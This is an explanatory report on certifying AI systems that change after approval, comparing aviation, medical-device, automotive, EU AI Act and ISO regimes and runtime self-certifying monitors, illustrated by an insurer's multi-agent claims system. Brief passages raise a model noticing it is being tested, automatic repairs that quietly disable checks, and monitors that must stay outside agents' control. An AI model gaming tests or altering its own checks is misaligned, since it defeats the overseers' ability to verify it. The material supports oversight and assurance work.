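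Thirteen had a negative opinion of these calculations. One said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Suppose an assessor of the payout case is 95% confident in each of its four supporting claims. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be about 81% confident that all four claims are true. That figure could be as high as 95% if all the doubts have the same cause, or as low as 80% in the worst case. None of these figures allows for a mistake in the argument, such as the monitor that starts again at 11:00.

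Thirteen of the 19 also mentioned effort as an obstacle. A real case can contain about 500 elements, and some methods need two to four numbers for each. At one minute per number, an assessor would need 17 to 33 hours, and the insurer would have to repeat much of this every quarter. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance, and nine doubted whether they could trust the methods' results. Graydon and Holloway, whose review Diemert cites, found that nobody had validated the published methods in practice and that many gave unexpected results in particular examples.

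Diemert's own method, Certus, replaces precise figures with expressions such as "very high" belief. The assessor writes rules that combine these beliefs and can lower them when an indicator crosses its limit or evidence is missing. For example, the insurer could write a rule that reduces belief in the payout claim as soon as a shutdown takes longer than three minutes. Diemert has tested Certus through analysis and a case study, but other practitioners have yet to show that they would reach similar judgements with it.

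The interviews are better evidence of the range of practice than of how common each method is, because Diemert recruited through professional contacts. Earlier surveys agree on some points. In a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners, Nair and colleagues found that respondents already considered judging confidence an important challenge. In a 2016 survey of 31, Doss and Kelly found that 90% recognised the importance of re-evaluating a case regularly.

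Eight of the 19 people Diemert interviewed thought assessing confidence should be mandatory, and another eight would recommend it. Many of those who did not choose "mandatory" said they would have if there were minimum criteria or a widely recognised method other than review.

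## What regulators and certification bodies accept

An assurance case leads to a certificate only if a body that can issue one accepts it. Aviation authorities currently accept AI that has finished learning, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree with it on some changes in advance. The insurer's household claims system falls under neither regime, but the insurer could use their methods. The certificates it can buy today mostly cover either its management practices or a single agent product.

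### Aircraft: AI that has stopped learning

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which completes its training before use and then stays the same, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. A program that recognises runways in camera images is learned AI if its developer finishes training it before installing it, but would be learning AI if it adjusted itself after every landing.

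For learned AI, the developer gathers evidence about one version, and the FAA accepts that version as part of the aircraft's design. The developer can use data from flights to train a better version, but has to assure that version too, which limits how often it can release updates. For learning AI, the FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process instead. The FAA leaves the methods for this to research and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

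Aviation relies on tracing each part of an aircraft's software design to a requirement, and each requirement to a broader one for the whole aircraft. This does not work even for learned AI, because nobody can trace the thousands of numbers in a neural network to requirements. The FAA proposes extensive stress tests to make up for this, and wants developers to gain experience on functions whose failure would do little harm before they move to critical ones.

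One of the FAA's examples of AI already in use is ACAS X, the latest generation of the collision-avoidance systems that tell airline pilots to climb or descend. According to the FAA, it uses risk models developed through machine learning. Two such systems coordinate by radio so that the aircraft don't both climb. Regulators can assess this interaction because a shared standard fixes the few messages that the systems exchange, and neither system learns in flight. The reservations that stop two payment copies from paying one claim are similar to these messages, unlike the free text that the insurer's agents write to one another.

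EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, limits its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The levels describe how much authority the AI has. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act under a person's full oversight. At Level 3, which the paper does not cover, it has full authority.

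EASA also restricts AI according to how much harm its failure could cause. Aviation software is graded by the worst effect of a failure: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) or D (minor). For supervised learning, which uses training examples labelled with correct answers, EASA will initially accept AI only at grade C or below. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without such labels, it will accept only grade D.

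In the concept paper, EASA wants the description of the operating conditions to include dependencies, so that the permitted range of one quantity can depend on another. The insurer could use this idea immediately, because its payout threshold has to fall as payment copies are added.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a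 draft of its next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests questions that authorities elsewhere could put to applicants about the system's purpose, its training data, the role of people, and how the operator detects drift or unexpected behaviour after release. None of the questions covers how the system behaves when it interacts with another AI system. According to the same paper, a software tool may need no qualification of its own if someone independently verifies everything it produces. By that reasoning, an assessor could worry less about an agent that proposes payments when ordinary software can fully check each one. The reasoning doesn't extend to an agent that writes letters explaining a policy, because people read only a few of the letters.

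It isn't obvious how either authority would classify the insurer's agents. Their language model stays fixed between replacements, so an applicant could call it learned AI. But the shared memory changes with every claim, and it can spread the mistake about burst garden pipes without any change to the model. The FAA's test is whether the implementation stays static in operation, which makes the system as a whole learning AI. EASA's wording refers to a frozen model, so an applicant might argue that the memory is only input data. An assessor who accepted that argument would approve a system that could behave quite differently a month later.

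### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA allows more change after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let it authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, explains what the agency expects.

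Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected bleeding in head scans. It wants to retrain the software every six months and to add scans from two more makes of scanner.

The company first describes each change. The FDA wants changes specific enough for someone to verify, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The company might instead write that it will retrain the network on new scans to find more bleeds, without changing the network's structure. The device generally has to keep its intended use, so the plan could not turn software that flags bleeding into software that recommends surgery.

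Next the company writes a modification protocol, which describes how it will collect and separate its data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. The protocol also sets pass marks in advance. Suppose the company has to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version finds at least 90% of bleeds. If the version finds the bleed in 470 of 500 test scans that contain one, its true rate is probably at least 92%, so it passes. If a version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version under the plan.

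The last part is an impact assessment. The company compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. For instance, retraining on scans from a new scanner might make the software worse at reading scans from the old ones. The company must also consider how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

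The FDA reviews all of this along with the device. Afterwards, the company follows the protocol for each update and keeps the records. A significant change outside the plan, such as a third make of scanner, can require a new submission.

The combined effect of updates matters because small losses add up. If a plan allows each version to find up to one percentage point fewer bleeds than the last, twelve updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 83% even though every update passed. A fixed minimum of 90% prevents this. The insurer's release test already compares each new model with a fixed limit of 12 failures in 200 runs.

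The impact assessment covers the device's other functions but usually not other companies' products. Insulin devices are an exception. In 2018 the FDA created a category for glucose monitors that can work with other companies' products, and in 2019 it did the same for insulin pumps and for the software that calculates doses. Each part has to meet published requirements, such as those for the monitor's accuracy and how reliably it communicates. The maker of the dosing software can therefore design for a stated level of error in the glucose readings, much as conditional safety certificates let a baler rely on a tractor. This approach is harder to apply to a repair firm's agent, which can send the insurer any text, than to a monitor that sends a number with a known meaning.

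### Road vehicles: a safety case that allows updates

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve the vehicles before sale. Two voluntary documents describe the evidence a maker should have about AI.

UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, first published in 2020, requires the maker to produce a safety case and lists topics it has to address, from sensor faults to pedestrian behaviour. An independent assessor checks whether the case covers them and whether its argument holds. The standard sets no pass mark for driving and no particular road test. The maker has to keep the case current using indicators from vehicles in service, so the maker can update the software after the assessment if it also updates the argument.

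ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to the AI inside a vehicle, such as a network that detects pedestrians. It adds to two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument that the training data, the tests and the monitoring after release make the AI safe enough, and for a new evaluation when this evidence no longer supports that conclusion. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

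Both documents let a maker include other automated vehicles among the hazards, but evidence is hard to get because each maker controls only its own software. For example, two cautious makes of car that each give way whenever the right of way is unclear might wait for each other indefinitely at a junction. If ten makers each released an update every month, each update would change how that make interacts with nine others, so 1,080 pairings would need retesting in a year. No maker could cover them all in its safety case without help from the other nine.

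### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. Its list of these uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling household claims. If the insurer started selling health insurance in the EU and had an agent set the premiums, it would have until December 2, 2027 to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to that date for listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

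Article 9 requires the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and update its risk assessment with what it learns after release. These steps resemble those of ISO 31000, so the insurer could keep its risk register and add harms to customers, such as a premium that unfairly excludes people with a disability.

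The Act also deals with feedback loops. Waller's 2025 slide presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes the Act's requirement to look for biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

A pricing agent can create a feedback loop even when its data contain no errors. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cyclists, of whom 800 cost it 100 dollars a year each and 200 cost it 1,000 dollars each, for an average of 280 dollars. The agent overestimates the risk and raises the premium, and half of the cheaper customers leave. The remaining 600 cost an average of 400 dollars, so the next year's data appear to confirm the agent's estimate. To detect this, the insurer has to track who leaves, because the claims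 records cover only the people who stayed.

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

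This resembles the FDA's plan but differs in who checks it. For most uses on the high-risk list, including insurance pricing, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and the result is what certifiers call a declaration. Nobody outside the insurer would have to agree that its list of planned changes was reasonable before it released the system, although an authority could challenge the list later.

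Article 43(4) also may not apply to the quarterly model change, because a supplier that replaces one fixed model with another isn't running a system that "continues to learn", as an agent that learns from each claim clearly does. The insurer could probably still rely on the general definition, which excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment. But it would have to describe the replacement in some detail, and it doesn't know what the next model will be like.

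The AI Act is the only one of these regimes that explicitly covers interactions with other AI systems in general. The technical documentation must describe these interactions where applicable, and Article 72 requires monitoring after release to include an analysis of them where relevant. A regulator could therefore ask the insurer how its pricing agent responds to customers' AI assistants that compare quotes all day. The Act doesn't specify a method for the analysis, and the duty to monitor begins only once the system is in use.

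### What a certificate for an organisation covers

The insurer could apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate today. The standard, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must state which ones it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

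Certification normally runs on a three-year cycle. Auditors first check whether the organisation is ready and then whether it does what its documents describe. They return at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. In the insurer's case, an auditor might pick two of the last four model changes and ask for the test reports, the approvals and the minutes of the meeting where managers accepted the remaining risk.

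ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), which governs the bodies that issue these certificates, adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. These include what the audit team must know about AI and how much time it needs for an audit. This should make it harder for a company to get a certificate from auditors who have never examined an AI system. Of the things routine certification needs, the standard mainly helps with competent assessors.

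A competent auditor examines an organisation's process, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose one insurer blocks a new model if it makes more than 12 wrong payments in 200 runs, and another blocks it only after 60. Both could receive a certificate if they justified their limits and followed them, although the auditor might question the limit of 60. Because the certificate covers the organisation and not its products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified organisations from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed.

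The certificate still has some value for an adaptive system because it gives a customer reason to believe that someone is responsible for the reassessment triggers and that last quarter's test took place. An insurer with no such process might not know in April whether its excellent test results from January still applied.

### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and testers try to make its agent give harmful answers, answer outside its task, invent facts, use tools unsafely or follow hostile instructions. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

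The connection to insurance gives the company that wrote the standard a reason to assess risks accurately, since insurers lose money when they underestimate them. The company also has a reason to certify many agents, because each one is potential business. Published failure rates for certified agents and comparable uncertified ones would show which incentive is stronger.

Quarterly tests suit an insurer whose supplier replaces the model every quarter, but only if the insurer schedules them to follow each replacement. If the testers come on March 1 and the supplier replaces the model on March 2, the new model could run for three months under a certificate based on tests of the old one.

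The original test categories cover one agent product at a time. A copy of the payment agent could pass all of them and still take part in a double payment, because that failure involves no invented fact, hostile instruction or misused tool. The certificate would be more useful to the insurer if it covered all seven agents as one product, because testers could then submit the same claim to the queue twice and check whether it is paid twice.

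### The regimes compared

The FAA row describes a roadmap and the EASA row describes guidance, so neither is a complete set of binding rules for AI.

| Regime | Subject of the approval or certificate | Change afterwards | Interaction with other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Learned AI as part of an aircraft | Each new version needs new assurance | Assessed where a shared standard exists, as for collision avoidance |
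| EASA's 2024 guidance | A frozen model with limited criticality | Excludes learning in operation | Concentrates on how people and one system share tasks |
| FDA | A device, with a change plan if the maker wants one | Free within the plan | Other functions of the device; shared requirements for some insulin devices |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The maker updates the case | A possible hazard in the case, with no prescribed joint test |
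| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety argument for AI in a vehicle | Monitoring and new evaluation | Left to the maker's analysis |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, often assessed by its provider | Planned changes need no new assessment | Described in the documents and, where relevant, analysed after release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Free, if the organisation follows its process | No test |
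| AIUC-1 | An agent product and its owner's controls | New tests at least every quarter | Not among the original test categories |

Some of these regimes approve fixed behaviour, while others approve limits and a method for changing the system within those limits. Researchers have proposed a third approach, in which the system checks while it runs whether its certificate still applies.

### Certify only frozen behaviour

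Supporters of frozen behaviour can point out that the approval evidence then describes the system people are using. If an aircraft's runway detector fails, investigators can load the approved version, feed it the same images and see what it did. If the detector had adjusted itself on every flight since approval, they would first have to reconstruct the version that was running. Freezing behaviour also makes responsibility easier to assign, because the FAA holds the designer, not the AI, responsible for how a system behaves, and a designer can more reasonably answer for a version it has examined.

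Under this approach, the insurer needs a new assessment for every model. If each assessment takes six weeks and the supplier withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one, the insurer has no certified system for six of the quarter's 13 weeks. It avoids this gap if it can keep using the old model until the new one is certified. A contract that keeps each model available for at least two months after the next one is released might therefore be the most valuable document in the insurer's application.

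The insurer also has to freeze the shared memory or restore an approved copy every night, which stops its agents from learning from past claims.

Freezing a model can leave a known flaw in place. Suppose fraudsters discover that the model accepts a certain forged letterhead, and they collect 2,000 dollars on each of five invoices a day. If the insurer has a corrected version but must wait six weeks for approval, it loses 420,000 dollars in that time. To prevent this, it would need an emergency rule, such as sending every invoice with that letterhead to a person. Freezing the insurer's agents also doesn't stop the repair firms' agents from learning to quote higher prices.

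### Certify an envelope with changes agreed in advance

The FDA and the EU both accept that banning changes can be harmful. A program that reads scans but never learns from its mistakes will keep missing the same bleeds. An agreed plan for changes also makes the manufacturer set the pass marks before it sees the results. After a year's work on a new version, a company will be tempted to explain away a narrow failure, and the plan removes much of its freedom to do so.

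For the insurer, the plan could permit a new model from the same supplier, provided the tools, payment limits and maximum of four copies stay the same. Under the protocol, the insurer would run its release test, then operate one payment copy for a few days while it measures shutdown times and adjusts the payout threshold to match. A model from another supplier or a new tool would require a new assessment.

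An assessor should ask what happens when a model fails the test. A device maker can keep selling the old version, but the insurer may no longer have the old model. The plan therefore needs either a period when both models are available or enough staff to handle urgent claims. Even if every new model lets only 3% of each injected error through, about one release in 32 will fail one of the four tests of judgement by chance, which gives the insurer a 32% chance of at least one such failure over three years and 12 models.

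The chance of passing a bad model also grows with the number of models tested. A model that lets 10% of one kind of error through has about a 3% chance of passing the test for that error. If all 12 models were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is about 32%. A certifier who approves the plan once is in effect approving 12 decisions, and should set the pass marks with all 12 in mind.

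The strongest objection is that "the supplier's next model" specifies when a change will happen but not what will change. The manufacturer of the scanner program decides what to retrain and why, whereas the insurer receives a finished model and has to find out what it can do. The new model might recognise more often than the old one that it is being tested, in which case the release test would measure something slightly different even with the same pass marks.

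### Let the system check its own certificate

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that both a system and its surroundings will change after certification. Recalling the system after every change would be wasteful, because many changes don't affect safety. But something has to detect the changes that do, and when a drone is far from its operator, its own software may be the only thing that can.

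Self-certification here means checking whether a system remains within the bounds under which it was certified. The system is not expected to certify itself again. If it leaves those bounds or comes close, it should act to keep the problem from getting worse.

The system needs two main models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and the self model describes the system's parts, what they should do and their condition. A decision-making program compares the two, and also uses descriptions of the system's tasks and of how it should communicate with people.

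In one example, a drone's certificate requires it to report its status to the ground at least once a second. The self model contains the rule that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When a sensor reports damage to the antenna, a monitor warns that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The decision-making program then looks for alternatives. If the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, the drone can still report. Otherwise, the drone may use other equipment or make an emergency landing.

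The example also shows how much depends on the self model. The rule lets the drone conclude from "the antenna doesn't work" that it can't send, can't receive or can't do either, but not which of these is true. A monitor that assumes the drone can't send will sometimes raise a false alarm. That is the safer mistake here, but a missing rule could just as easily lead to a missed alarm.

Fisher and colleagues argue that such monitors are often easier to verify than the whole system because they are simpler. They expect engineers to write the first ones by hand, since a safety case is a large, informal document and extracting its limits automatically would be very hard. The monitors must also leave enough computing power for the system's real work. The paper presents a design, which Fisher and colleagues describe as unfinished.

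The insurer could derive monitors from its payout case to check that at most four copies are running, that each shutdown takes no more than three minutes, and that the model's version number matches the certificate. On the day of the quarterly change, the version monitor would detect the new model and restrict payments to one copy until people had completed the tests. This helps guard against a change that nobody announced within the company, but it can't establish that the new model is good enough.

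A supplier might also alter a model without changing its version number. To detect this, the insurer could send the same 200 test claims through the agents every night. If the alteration changed the answers to 1% of such claims, the insurer would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one difference. But a language model's answers can vary from run to run even when the model is unaltered, so the insurer would first have to learn how many differences are normal.

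Fisher and colleagues describe a similar limit for sensors. A system can easily detect that a sensor is reporting ten times a second instead of 20, but false values that arrive on time are much harder to detect. An assessment agent that handles 5,000 claims a day in the correct format but misreads every policy on garden pipes has the second kind of fault.

Some researchers want systems to examine changes before making them. Gamble (2019), in *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems*, describes software that estimates whether a planned repair would violate properties that engineers had verified. The tests used two in-house case studies and a set of simulated wearable devices. Gamble also gives examples of an automatic tool's repairs, after which the program no longer checks for enemies or simply records a target as collected. The insurer would face the same danger if it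 let an agent repair the payment software and judged the repair only by whether claims were processed faster.

The checking software must therefore stay outside the agents' control, and each change to it needs its own approval. In practice, a system that checks its own certificate still contains a part that stays fixed between approvals. Fisher and colleagues describe the system as acting on the manufacturer's behalf, which fits the FAA's view that people remain responsible. If a monitor at the insurer wrongly allowed payments to continue after a storm, the insurer would be responsible.
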